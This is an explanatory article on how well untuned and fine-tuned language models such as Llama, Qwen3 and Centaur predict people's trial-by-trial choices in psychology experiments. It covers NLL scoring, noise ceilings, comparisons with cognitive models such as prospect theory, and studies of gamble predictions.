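# Do large language models reproduce human choices without being trained to, and what would it show if they did?

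## What does it mean for a language model to reproduce human choices?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It uses a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers tune until the network predicts enormous quantities of human writing well. Although developers don't design it as a model of the mind, people wrote the text it is trained on, and much of that text describes their decisions, such as which bet they took, what they bought, and why they regretted it. Psychologists have therefore asked whether a language model, with no further training, can predict what a participant in an experiment will choose, and how its predictions compare with those of the formal models they build for that purpose.

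The early tests treated the language model as one more participant. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) describes one such test with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 did better than people in a game of repeated choices by sticking with whatever had earned the most reward so far. But it stopped improving after a few rounds, while people explored and went on learning. That a model can outperform people without choosing as they do is a reason to compare individual choices rather than performance. Binz and Schulz therefore measured how much probability LLaMA, a language model from Meta, assigned to the choices people had made, and found that it predicted them hardly better than guessing would.

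### From experiment to text

For any of this to work, the experiment has to become text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 published experiments by hand into a collection named Psych-101. One document there holds one participant's whole session: the instructions, close to the original wording, and then every trial in order, with what the participant saw, chose and got. Take the two-armed bandit, a standard laboratory game in which a player chooses again and again between two slot machines with unknown payouts. A made-up session in the same style runs like this:

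> There are two slot machines, F and J. In each round you pick one of them and win some points. Try to collect a high total.
>
> You press F and win 62 points. You press J and win 41 points. You press F and win 58 points. You press

The text stops just before a choice. The language model might assign a probability of 0.64 to F and 0.33 to J, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The researcher records the probability of the key the participant pressed, adds that key and its payout to the text, and moves on to the next round. (In practice, one pass over the finished transcript gives all the probabilities at once.) Psychologists call this trial-level prediction because each choice is predicted separately.

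The participant's record stays in the text throughout. An untuned model, one that researchers use as released without training it further on human choices, starts with no information about this participant. By round forty, its input includes thirty-nine of the participant's choices, and if the participant tends to switch after a bad payout, the model can use that pattern to predict the next choice. Its weights stay fixed, so all the adaptation comes from the text.

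Transcription also changes the task somewhat. *Centaur*, the preprint of the same study (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reprints part of a categorisation experiment in which participants looked at geometric figures and sorted them into categories E and K. The transcript describes each figure in words, such as "a big black square" or "a small white triangle", so the model is given the size, colour and shape that participants had to notice for themselves. Experiments that can't be put into words, for example because they depend on fine visual detail or movement, are left out of the collection, which the published version acknowledges as a selection bias.

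### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice actually made:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(c_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the participant's choice on trial $t$, $h_t$ is everything in the transcript before that choice, and $N$ is the number of choices. Lower values are better.

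Suppose a participant makes three choices, to which the model had given probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, with a mean of about 0.65. The model therefore scores only slightly better than always assigning 0.5 to each option, which gives 0.69, even though it favoured the option the participant chose two times out of three. Most of its total comes from the one choice it had rated unlikely. If it had given that choice a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the mean would have risen to 1.24, far worse than 0.69. If the model gives a probability of exactly zero to something a participant then does, the score becomes infinite. *CogJev* (2026), a test of decision models on cognitive experiments, notes that some scoring schemes put in a small floor to prevent this.

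Psychologists used this measure long before language models came along. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains how to fit any model of behaviour by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to single choices. Researchers can therefore use the same measure to compare a formula with two parameters and a network with seventy billion.

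The score means little without the number of options, because guessing among $k$ options gives an NLL of $\ln k$: 0.69 for two options, 1.10 for three, and 1.39 for four. In the preprint's full results, the untuned Llama 3.1 70B, a later model from Meta, scores 0.58 on the two-category sorting task and 0.88 on a bandit with four machines. Relative to chance, the model predicts the bandit choices much better, even though its raw score there is worse. The sorting score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.56 for the choice made, where guessing gives 0.50, and the bandit score corresponds to 0.41, where guessing gives 0.25.

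Other features of a task also affect the score. The same model scores 0.006 on a task whose responses are almost perfectly predictable, and 1.38 on a memory task in which participants sometimes typed whole words, so that the log-probabilities of several pieces of text are added together for one answer. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) prints $\ln k$ in its results table for reference wherever the number of options allows it. An average over many experiments hides these differences between tasks, and comparing two models on the same task is safer than comparing one model's scores on two tasks.

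Researchers also have to decide how to treat the probability a model assigns to words that aren't possible answers. *CogJev* points out that scoring over the permitted answers and scoring over the full vocabulary give different results, and the gap can be large. Suppose a model assigns 0.4 to F, 0.2 to J and 0.4 to other words, and the participant presses F. The full-vocabulary score is 0.92, which is worse than a coin flip. If the probabilities of the two permitted answers are rescaled to sum to one, F gets 0.67 and the same model scores 0.41. A low score over the full vocabulary therefore reflects both learning the answer format and predicting the person's choice.

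### The noise ceiling

No model could predict human choices with zero error, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used series of choices to estimate how much cash each of 25 graduate students found as attractive as a given gamble. They repeated this for six gambles in another session some days later, and the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55.

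To score well, a model has to match how random a person's choices are as well as which option they prefer. Suppose a person presses F 70% of the time and J otherwise, and nothing in the record predicts which they will press on a given trial. The best possible forecast gives F a probability of 0.7, and its average NLL over many trials is 0.61. A model that gives F a probability of 0.9 also favours the right option, but its average NLL is 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 0.5.

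The noise ceiling is the best score a model can attain. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a methods paper from neuroscience, defines it as an estimate of how well the true model, the one that generated the data, would perform. Where many people answer the same questions, researchers can estimate the ceiling by using people's answers to predict each other's. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does this for judgements about faces. It compares each participant with the average over all participants to get an upper bound, and with the average over everyone else to get a lower bound. For choices between lotteries and similar options, *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) instead trains flexible models to predict choice rates from the features of each problem and takes their accuracy as the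 limit. By that measure, the paper's own theory captures over 90% of the predictable variation in lottery choices, and 70% where options differ on several attributes. Those percentages are for a representative chooser and don't measure how well the theory captures differences between people.

A noise ceiling is harder to estimate in learning tasks, because two players of a bandit task soon have different histories and never face the same question again. Binz and colleagues could estimate a ceiling for only two of their experiments, and their preprint reports that their trained model scored well above it in both. This happened because the standard estimate treats every answer as independent, while the model could use the participant's earlier answers. A noise ceiling limits only models that use the same information as the estimate.

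Without a ceiling for comparison, a raw score can mislead about which model is right. Wilson and Collins built two artificial learners with nearly the same learning curve. The first took account of the picture shown on each trial, and the second ignored it. A model of the first kind predicted the second learner's choices better than the first learner's, because the second learner behaved less randomly.

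### What "out of the box" can mean

A base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems step by step or act as an assistant, which makes it a post-trained model. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are post-trained models.

To a psychologist, base and post-trained models are both "out of the box", since neither has been specially trained on participants' choices. The ambiguity matters because the two often predict people differently, and a paper that reports a result about "language models" may have tested either. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. It reports that most earlier studies used post-trained models because these are easier to access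 and prompt. Access also affects measurement. If a company offers only a chat service and doesn't release the model's probabilities, researchers have to ask for an answer many times and count the responses, which is a cruder measurement than reading off a probability for each choice.

Here, a fine-tuned model is one that researchers have trained further on records of human choices. The best known is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101, a dataset of such records. This is also a form of post-training, but post-training usually aims to make an assistant give good answers, while Centaur is trained to give the answer the participant gave, even when it was a mistake.

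### Cognitive models

Researchers compare language models with cognitive models, which are formulas with a few interpretable parameters, each built for one kind of task. Two examples cover a large part of the relevant experiments.

Prospect theory describes choices between gambles. It replaces the amounts of money with subjective values and the probabilities with decision weights. In the version of Tversky and Kahneman, an amount $x$, counted as a gain or loss from where the person stands, has the value

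$$v(\text{gain of } x) = x^{\alpha}, \qquad v(\text{loss of } x) = -\lambda\,x^{\beta}$$

and a probability $p$ of a gain has the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with a formula of the same shape for losses. The median estimates from their 25 students were 0.88 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, 2.25 for $\lambda$, 0.61 for $\gamma$ and 0.69 for its counterpart on the loss side. Each number has a meaning. Exponents below one make the second hundred dollars worth less than the first. A $\lambda$ of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is loss aversion. And the weighting curve inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones: a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, a 99% chance as about 91%.

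The value of a gamble with one prize is the value of the prize times the weight of its probability. With the median parameters, an even chance of \$200 or nothing is worth about \$75 in cash, and the students' median was \$76. For a 1% chance of \$200, which has an expected value of \$2, the formulas give about \$7.50, compared with the students' \$10. The fit isn't perfect, but a few parameters reproduce both the students' caution and their taste for long shots.

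A gamble's value isn't yet a probability of choosing it. For that, modellers add a choice rule, most often the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\beta Q_k)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta Q_i)}$$

where $Q_k$ is the value of option $k$, and $\beta$ (no relation to the exponent above) sets how strictly choices follow values. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random; as $\beta$ grows, the best option wins nearly every time.

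In a bandit game nobody states the values, and the player has to learn them. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Wilson and Collins use as their running example, does this by moving the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards the latest reward $r$:

$$Q_k \leftarrow Q_k + \alpha\,(r - Q_k)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the short session above, with points divided by 100, starting values of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate for F rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and then 0.57, and the estimate for J falls from 0.5 to 0.455. With $\beta = 5$, the softmax gives F a probability of 0.64 on the next press. The language model also gives a probability for this choice, so both can be scored the same way.

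"The cognitive model" of a task is always a particular version, and versions differ. The prospect theory model that Binz and colleagues fitted for their comparison weights probabilities with a straight line instead of the usual curve. Their learning model extends the textbook rule with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and terms for repeating earlier choices. They fitted one set of parameters to 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%. Testing on new people matters because, as Wilson and Collins remark, a "model" with one parameter for every choice would fit perfectly and explain nothing. This procedure also gives the cognitive model an advantage over an untuned language model, because the cognitive model has already been fitted to other people in the same experiment.

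### Four claims under one name

A language model could "reproduce human choices" in at least four different senses, and it can do so in one sense without doing so in another.

NLL measures trial-level prediction. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale (2026)*, which presents a compact model scored by NLL, calls a good fit necessary but not sufficient for a model of human cognition. That seems right, and the other three claims show some of what else is needed.

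A model can match a group's average choices without predicting individuals well. Suppose a hundred people play ten rounds each, and seventy always press F while thirty always press J. A model that gives F a probability of 0.7 every time matches the group average exactly but can't tell the two kinds of player apart. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) is 0.61 per choice. A model that expects everyone to repeat their previous press would score close to zero after the first round. The average may be enough for surveys and policy forecasts, but a theory of how a person decides also has to account for individual choices.

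A model may also share a named bias with people, such as loss aversion. This means that some summary of its choices leans the same way as theirs, but the lean can be of any size. With the value function above and probability weighting left aside, a chooser with $\lambda = 1.1$ wants a possible win of about \$111 before accepting an even chance of losing \$100. With $\lambda = 4$ the figure is about \$483. Both choosers are loss averse, but they disagree about most of the bets in between, including the one with a possible win of \$202, the students' median. So a list of shared biases is rather weak evidence of how well a model would predict any given choice.

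The last claim is about open-loop simulation, in which the model makes every choice itself, and its own choices and their payouts go back into the text in place of a participant's. Binz and colleagues consider this "a much stronger test" than prediction, because in trial-level prediction the participant's real choices keep correcting the model. If a player leaves a machine that has started paying less, the switch appears in the transcript, and a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only on the trial where the player switches.

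Wilson and Collins describe an example from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which a reward-learning program takes the place of the participant in a task where the better option becomes the worse one partway through. A model that only repeats earlier choices fits the data better, on every quantitative measure, than a model that stays after a win and shifts after a loss. But when the repeating model plays by itself, it never reverses its preference, because rewards have no effect on it.

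## How close do untuned models come to cognitive models, choice by choice?

The main comparison comes from the study that introduced Centaur. Its dataset, Psych-101, holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues chose experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and together covered a broad range of tasks. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, and the participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries. The study used the held-out participants' choices to score untuned Llama 3.1 70B (a base model from 2024), Centaur, and fourteen cognitive and statistical models that together covered most of the tasks.

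Centaur is the same Llama with a small addition. Binz and colleagues left all of Llama's own weights as they were, compressed to four bits each, and trained a correction alongside each weight matrix. Where a layer of Llama turns its input $X$ into $XW$, the same layer of Centaur computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where $L_1$ has only eight columns and $L_2$ only eight rows. If $W$ is a square matrix with 8,192 rows, it contains 67 million numbers, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ together contain about 131,000. Over the whole network, the additions come to 0.15% of Llama's parameters. Training took one pass through the data, about five days on a single graphics processor. Only the participants' answers counted towards the training error, so the model gained nothing by predicting the instructions.

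On the test participants, Centaur had an average NLL of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for untuned Llama. The typical probability each gave to the choice a person made (the geometric mean, $e^{-\text{NLL}}$) was therefore 0.64 for Centaur, 0.57 for the cognitive models and 0.56 for Llama. So Llama, without being trained to predict participants, came very close to models that psychologists had designed and fitted to do so.

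Small gaps in NLL add up over a session. With a gap of 0.02 per choice, the cognitive models assign a sequence of a hundred choices about seven times the probability that Llama does. Over the same number of choices, the gap of 0.14 between Llama and Centaur produces a factor of more than a million. On a single choice, though, even the larger gap is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores.

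Response times show a similar pattern. People tend to answer more slowly when they are less certain (Hick's law), so a model's uncertainty about a choice should help predict how long the choice took. Binz and colleagues fitted statistical models to nearly four million response times. These explained 75% of the variance when they used Llama's uncertainty as the predictor, 77% when they used the cognitive models' uncertainty, and 87% when they used Centaur's. This isn't really independent evidence, since the uncertainty is calculated from the same choice probabilities.

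### The ranking depends on the averaging

The 0.56 and 0.58 are averages over individual responses, so a long experiment with many participants counts for much more than a short one. The preprint by Binz and colleagues also gives a score for each of 40 paradigms, that is, task designs, some of which cover several experiments. Cognitive models exist for 32 of them, and untuned Llama has the better score in 24. If each of the 32 paradigms gets equal weight, Llama averages 0.66 and the cognitive models 0.73, which reverses the order. (Centaur averages 0.52.)

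Neither average is the correct one. The first is about a choice drawn at random from the collection, and the second is about a task drawn at random. The second also has a defect of its own, because tasks with many options have large scores and can dominate the mean. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* deals with this by calculating how far a model gets from guessing towards perfect prediction:

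$$\frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}}{\ln k}$$

where $k$ is the number of options. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The paper gives this figure for 34 experiments that have both a cognitive model and a fixed number of options. It doesn't give it for untuned Llama 70B, but it does for Qwen3-14B, a newer base model from the Chinese company Alibaba with a fifth as many parameters. The table below combines those figures with a count of paradigms from the Centaur preprint.

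| Kind of task | Untuned Llama 70B beats the cognitive model | Share above guessing: untuned Qwen3-14B | Share above guessing: cognitive models | Share above guessing: Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions between described options | 7 of 9 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Bandits and other reward learning | 7 of 9 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Choices in several linked steps | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
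| Memory | 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Categories and judgements learned from feedback | 3 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Other | 1 of 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| All | 24 of 32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

On this measure the untuned model is slightly ahead overall. The cognitive models lead in reward learning, but that lead depends on the horizon task, in which players choose between two slot machines knowing how many choices they have left. The cognitive model does unusually well on this task, and five of the 34 experiments are versions of it. Without those five, the same calculation gives 0.37 for Qwen3-14B and 0.32 for the cognitive models.

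Llama's success in all four memory tasks is less impressive than it looks. In three of them, and in three tasks of other kinds, the "cognitive model" is a table of fitted numbers rather than a theory. The table takes the correct answer as input and returns how often people give each response when that answer is correct. It therefore assumes that everybody makes errors at the same rate throughout the session. Llama has to work out the correct answer, but the transcript also shows it whether the participant has been making many mistakes.

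The eight paradigms on which Llama does worse are more informative. Three involve learning from rewards. These are the horizon task (0.52 against 0.36), probabilistic instrumental learning (0.54 against 0.50), and the two-step task, where the margin is only 0.003. The other five are a categorisation task, choices between money now and money later, choices between described gambles, a grammar quiz, and an odd-one-out task in which people pick which of three objects doesn't belong.

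Llama does worse than guessing on three of these tasks. It scores 1.14 on the odd-one-out task, where guessing gives 1.10, and 0.73 and 0.76 on the money-over-time and gambling tasks, where guessing gives 0.69. A model can only do worse than guessing by confidently predicting choices that people don't make.

In the odd-one-out task and the grammar quiz, the cognitive models have an advantage because they draw on other participants' answers, which an untuned model doesn't have. Those answers are a very good guide when many people answer the same questions. The odd-one-out model describes each object by sixteen numbers, which Binz and colleagues estimated from other participants' answers about the same objects. The baseline for the grammar quiz uses only how often other participants gave each answer at each point in the session, not the questions themselves. It scores 1.41, better than both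 Llama (1.99) and Centaur (1.44). Binz and colleagues write that Centaur beats the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the preprint's table has two exceptions, the grammar quiz and the horizon task.

### An uneven contest

Unlike Llama, the cognitive models were fit to other people in the same experiment. But they used one set of parameters for everybody and couldn't adjust those parameters to the person they were predicting, while Llama could, in principle, adapt to that person's earlier choices.

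If some people nearly always press F and others nearly always press J, a model with one fixed preference for everybody can't capture the difference. It could have exactly the right theory of how each person chooses and still lose the comparison by a wide margin. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by fitting each participant separately, as Binz and colleagues do in a case study later in their paper.

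How large the handicap is depends on the task. The reward-learning models do use the participant's own record, because they update the value of each option after every payout. Only the parameters, such as the learning rate, are the same for everyone. The model for money now or later uses nothing from the record. It values an amount $x$ that arrives after a delay $D$ as

$$V = \frac{x}{1 + aD}$$

and a single $a$ has to serve for patient and impatient people alike. After a dozen choices, Llama has plenty of evidence about which kind of person it is dealing with. It loses this paradigm anyway, so having the record in the prompt doesn't guarantee that an untuned model makes good use of it.

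To test how much Centaur relies on the record of a participant's other choices, Binz and colleagues removed that record from the prompt for the money-over-time task and a large set of gambles. Centaur then only matched the cognitive models and reached roughly half of the estimated noise ceiling, so its lead on these two tasks seems to come from the record. An untuned model may well depend on the record even more, since it hasn't been trained on how other participants behave. Researchers would need separate tests that remove parts of the prompt to find out exactly what the models use, such as facts about the task or habits in the sequence of answers.

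The quality of the baselines also matters. For categorisation, the study uses the generalized context model, which predicts that people will put a new item in the category whose remembered members it most resembles. The standard version can give some features more weight than others, for example to represent a person who attends to colour and ignores size. The version in the preprint leaves out these weights and has a single free parameter.

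The cognitive model's baseline score for the gardening task looks wrong. Participants decide whether to accept or reject an option, so guessing scores 0.69, but the cognitive model does worse, at 0.91. Setting one of the model's parameters to zero makes it guess, so a successful fit should score no worse than 0.69 on the participants used for fitting. It would be strange for new participants in the same experiment to be so much harder to predict. I think a problem with the fitting procedure is more likely than a problem with the theory.

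The 24 wins out of 32 are therefore wins against these particular baselines, and better-fitted ones would probably reduce that number.

### Changing the story or the rules

Binz and colleagues also tested the models on experiments outside Psych-101. This comparison is more even in one respect, because the cognitive models no longer have parameters fitted to other people in the same experiment.

The first test uses the two-step task, which psychologists designed to separate two ways of learning from rewards. In the usual version, the player picks one of two rockets. Rocket 1 flies to planet A 70% of the time and to planet B the other 30%, and rocket 2 does the reverse. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may give the player treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly during the session, so the player has to keep learning.

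Suppose rocket 1 makes its less common trip, to planet B, and an alien there pays out. A player who simply repeats whatever led to a reward will take rocket 1 again. A player who thinks about the routes will switch to rocket 2, because rocket 2 is the one that usually goes to planet B. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based. (The "model" here is the player's own picture of where the rockets go.)

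The model-based value of a rocket is the value of the best alien on each planet, weighted by the chance of landing there. If the best alien on planet A pays 40% of the time and the best on planet B pays 80%, rocket 1 is worth $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52$ and rocket 2 is worth 0.68. The model-free value comes from rewards alone, through an update much like the Rescorla-Wagner rule. People do some of each, so the cognitive model mixes the two values:

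$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1 - w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

It then adds a tendency to repeat the last choice of rocket and turns the result into probabilities with a softmax.

On the rocket version, which is in Psych-101, untuned Llama and the cognitive model score almost the same, at 0.608 and 0.604. The new test keeps the rules but replaces the rockets with magic carpets. On this test, Llama scores 0.63, the cognitive model 0.61 and Centaur 0.51. Guessing scores 0.69, so Llama and the cognitive model are both closer to guessing than to Centaur.

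The cognitive model's parameters in that test came from the rocket version. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), a critique of Centaur, reports an NLL of 0.59 on new participants when the same kind of model is fitted to other participants in the study that supplied the magic-carpet data. So the change of story raised the cognitive model's NLL by perhaps 0.02, and its lead over untuned Llama would be about twice as large if it were fitted to magic-carpet data.

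The second test changes the rules by using Maggie's farm, a bandit task with three options. Psych-101 has bandits with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Llama scores 0.62 and the cognitive model 0.98, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.54 and 0.38, compared with 0.33 for guessing. This is the untuned model's largest lead among the changed tasks, but it mostly shows that the cognitive model's parameters didn't transfer. They were fitted to the two-option horizon task, and anyone with data from Maggie's farm would refit them. A softmax setting that suits one range of payouts can make choices far too random or too deterministic in another.

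Still, the comparison is fair for a researcher planning a new experiment, who has no data yet. The third test, a set of logical reasoning problems, is a stronger example. Binz and colleagues had no cognitive model to compare there, because nothing in Psych-101 was similar enough to fit one to. Llama scored 1.92 and Centaur 1.65. An untuned language model will at least produce a prediction for any task that someone can describe.

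### Model size and unseen experiments

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026) examines how much model size matters by testing fourteen base models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on Psych-101.

Before fine-tuning, bigger models predict people's choices better. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 0.731, and the largest, with 14 billion, averages 0.647 (lower is better). Fine-tuning helps far more than size does. It brings the smallest Qwen3 down to 0.528, well below the largest untuned one. The average gain from fine-tuning across the eight Qwen3 and Llama models is 0.188. The gain shrinks as the models grow, from 0.203 for the smallest Qwen3 to 0.138 for the largest, so larger untuned models already have some of what fine-tuning supplies.

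These averages can't be compared with the Centaur study's 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58, because they cover 38 tasks and give each the same weight, while the Centaur study averages over responses. When the same paper evaluates Centaur, it gets 0.524 rather than 0.44. On the 34 experiments where the paper allows a direct comparison, the untuned Qwen3-14B is slightly ahead of the cognitive models, although comparing its average of 0.647 with their 0.56 would suggest that it was far behind.

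Untuned models compare better with fine-tuned ones on new experiments. The paper uses eighteen experiments, including language tasks and tests of attention, that are in Psych-201 but weren't in Psych-101. The best untuned model, again Qwen3-14B, scores 0.869 on them. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models do better, the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, whereas all fourteen beat it on Psych-101.

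Fine-tuning still improves the average score of each of the eight Qwen3 and Llama models on the new experiments. But for Qwen3-14B the gain falls from 0.138 on Psych-101 to about 0.08, and fine-tuning no longer makes up for a small model's size. It also makes predictions worse on some tasks. In the Stroop task, where people have to ignore a distracting word, it raised the NLL of the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters from 0.28 to 0.63. A good part of what fine-tuning adds therefore seems specific to the kinds of experiment in the training set. The eighteen new experiments have no published cognitive-model scores, so they can't show how untuned models compare with cognitive models on new tasks.

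### Can an untuned model match Centaur?

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that models can predict human choices better than a cognitive model without being tuned to do so, at least on the two-step task. They tested five post-trained models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None had any training on Psych-101, but each could look up a file with information about the task's reward scheme, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Llama 4 Maverick did best, with an NLL of about 0.54, and the others scored between 0.55 and 0.58. All five did better than the published scores for untuned Llama 3.1 and the cognitive model. Llama 4 Maverick's score was 0.028 worse than Centaur's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.095).

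Da Pelo and colleagues use this result mainly to argue that predicting people well doesn't show that a model works as people do. The result is weak evidence that an untuned model equals Centaur, for several reasons.

One is how they measured the probabilities. The services they used didn't consistently provide them, so they had each model make every choice 150 times and counted how often its answer matched the person's. Even at its best, this method is coarse. If a model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.6, an estimate from 150 answers will typically be off by about 0.04. If it gives that choice a probability of one in a thousand, the count will usually be zero, which makes the score infinite.

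Da Pelo and colleagues made this worse by running the models at temperature 0, where a model should always give its most probable answer. A model that gives F a probability of 0.6 and J a probability of 0.4 should then answer F in all 150 attempts, and its estimated probability of F would be 1. In practice, as they point out, hosted models vary a little even at this setting. But the counts then measure that leftover variation, and there's no reason to expect it to match the model's probabilities. They describe the comparison with Centaur as descriptive rather than like for like.

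The non-significant p-value doesn't show equality either, because the data may be compatible with a large difference as well as with none. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.06 in Centaur's favour, and the top of that range is half of Centaur's lead over untuned Llama 3.1 on this task. The test used only 300 human decisions, compared with 9,702 for Centaur's score, and Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the spread of Centaur's scores from published error bars. The other four models were significantly worse than Centaur by the same test.

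To show that two models are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible and show that the true difference is smaller than that. Binz and colleagues did this for a different question. They used a margin of three points to test whether Centaur earns about as many points as people do in the horizon task.

The models may also have had information that participants lacked. Participants learn the reward only after they choose, but the file included the current trial's reward information. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it in a control test, the NLL rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, almost as bad as guessing. If the models could look up the reward before predicting the choice, the 0.54 is weak evidence of how well they predict people using only what the participant knew.

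Many companies don't release these probabilities for their commercial models, so most of the trial-level evidence comes from open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen3, which anyone can download and run. Larger models did better within each of these families. It's unclear whether the biggest commercial systems would do better still, because they are also post-trained, which can make a model worse at predicting people.

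## How well do they predict one-off choices, such as between gambles?

When someone makes a single choice from a description, a language model usually has only that description to base its prediction on, whereas the transcript of a learning task soon gives it some information about the person. Most researchers who study one-off choices therefore compare a model's answers with the share of people who picked each option, rather than trying to predict individuals.

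Some researchers ask the model which option a person will choose, while others ask it to choose for itself. The answers may differ, just as an economist who predicts that people will buy lottery tickets may not buy any.

### Gambles described in numbers

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked both questions about choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. A problem might offer \$5 for certain or an even chance of \$10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback. The human choices weren't strictly one-off, because participants could learn a little between rounds, and the models' prompts didn't mention this.

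The five models are all post-trained, and they are now old because the tests date from 2024. The main prompt described two gambling machines and asked which one "a person" would choose. In one version the model had to answer A or B immediately, and in the other it reasoned step by step first. The table shows how well the predictions correlate with people's actual choices, and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability).

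| Model | With people, answering at once | With people, reasoning first | With expected value, answering at once | With expected value, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

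Reasoning brought GPT-4o's predictions closer to people's choices, but much closer to the expected-value rule. People's own choices correlated at 0.48 with that rule. The published errors imply that the option most people preferred had the higher expected value in about 74% of the problems. After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted the higher-value option in about 97% of them.

The correlations also hide a second fault. After reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, so each prediction was effectively 0% or 100%, while people were often divided. If such answers split evenly between A and B, the mean squared error of the predictions is

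$$\text{MSE} = s^2 + 0.25 - r s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the human shares across problems and $r$ is the correlation with them. GPT-4 Turbo had an $r$ of 0.63 and an error of 0.16, which gives an $s$ of about 0.22. A forecaster who answered "half of them" to every problem would have had an error of about $s^2$, or 0.05. None of the five models got below 0.11 when predicting a person.

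Some of that error comes from the answer format, because a single A or B can't express a 70% share. When Liu and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each machine, GPT-4 Turbo's error with reasoning fell to 0.12. That was still more than twice the constant forecast's error, and the model's correlation with people stayed at about 0.62.

When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose for itself, again after reasoning, its choices correlated at 0.62 with people's and at 0.91 with the expected-value rule. Both correlations were almost the same when it predicted people's choices, so asking about "a person" made very little difference.

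The prompt may be partly responsible. It describes the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to predict the higher expected value. It also says that the participant will get 10% of the reward as a bonus, and nothing if the reward is negative. Under that rule, in some problems with losses, the option with the higher expected value, which the study treats as the "rational" answer, isn't the one that pays the participant most on average. For example, if the choice is between a certain \$2 and an even chance of winning \$20 or losing \$30, the gamble loses \$5 on average, but its expected bonus is \$1, against 20 cents for the certain option.

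When the prompt asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices instead of a person's, the correlation between its predictions and expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, while their correlation with human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. Changing the person's age and sex made hardly any difference. GPT-4o could therefore make less rational predictions that matched human choices better, but prompts about people didn't elicit them.

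The immediate answers had a different problem. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 behavioural models, including prospect theory, to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4 Turbo took probabilities at face value most of the time and otherwise ignored them completely. A mixture of the same kind also fits people's choices best, but its second part only distorts probabilities.

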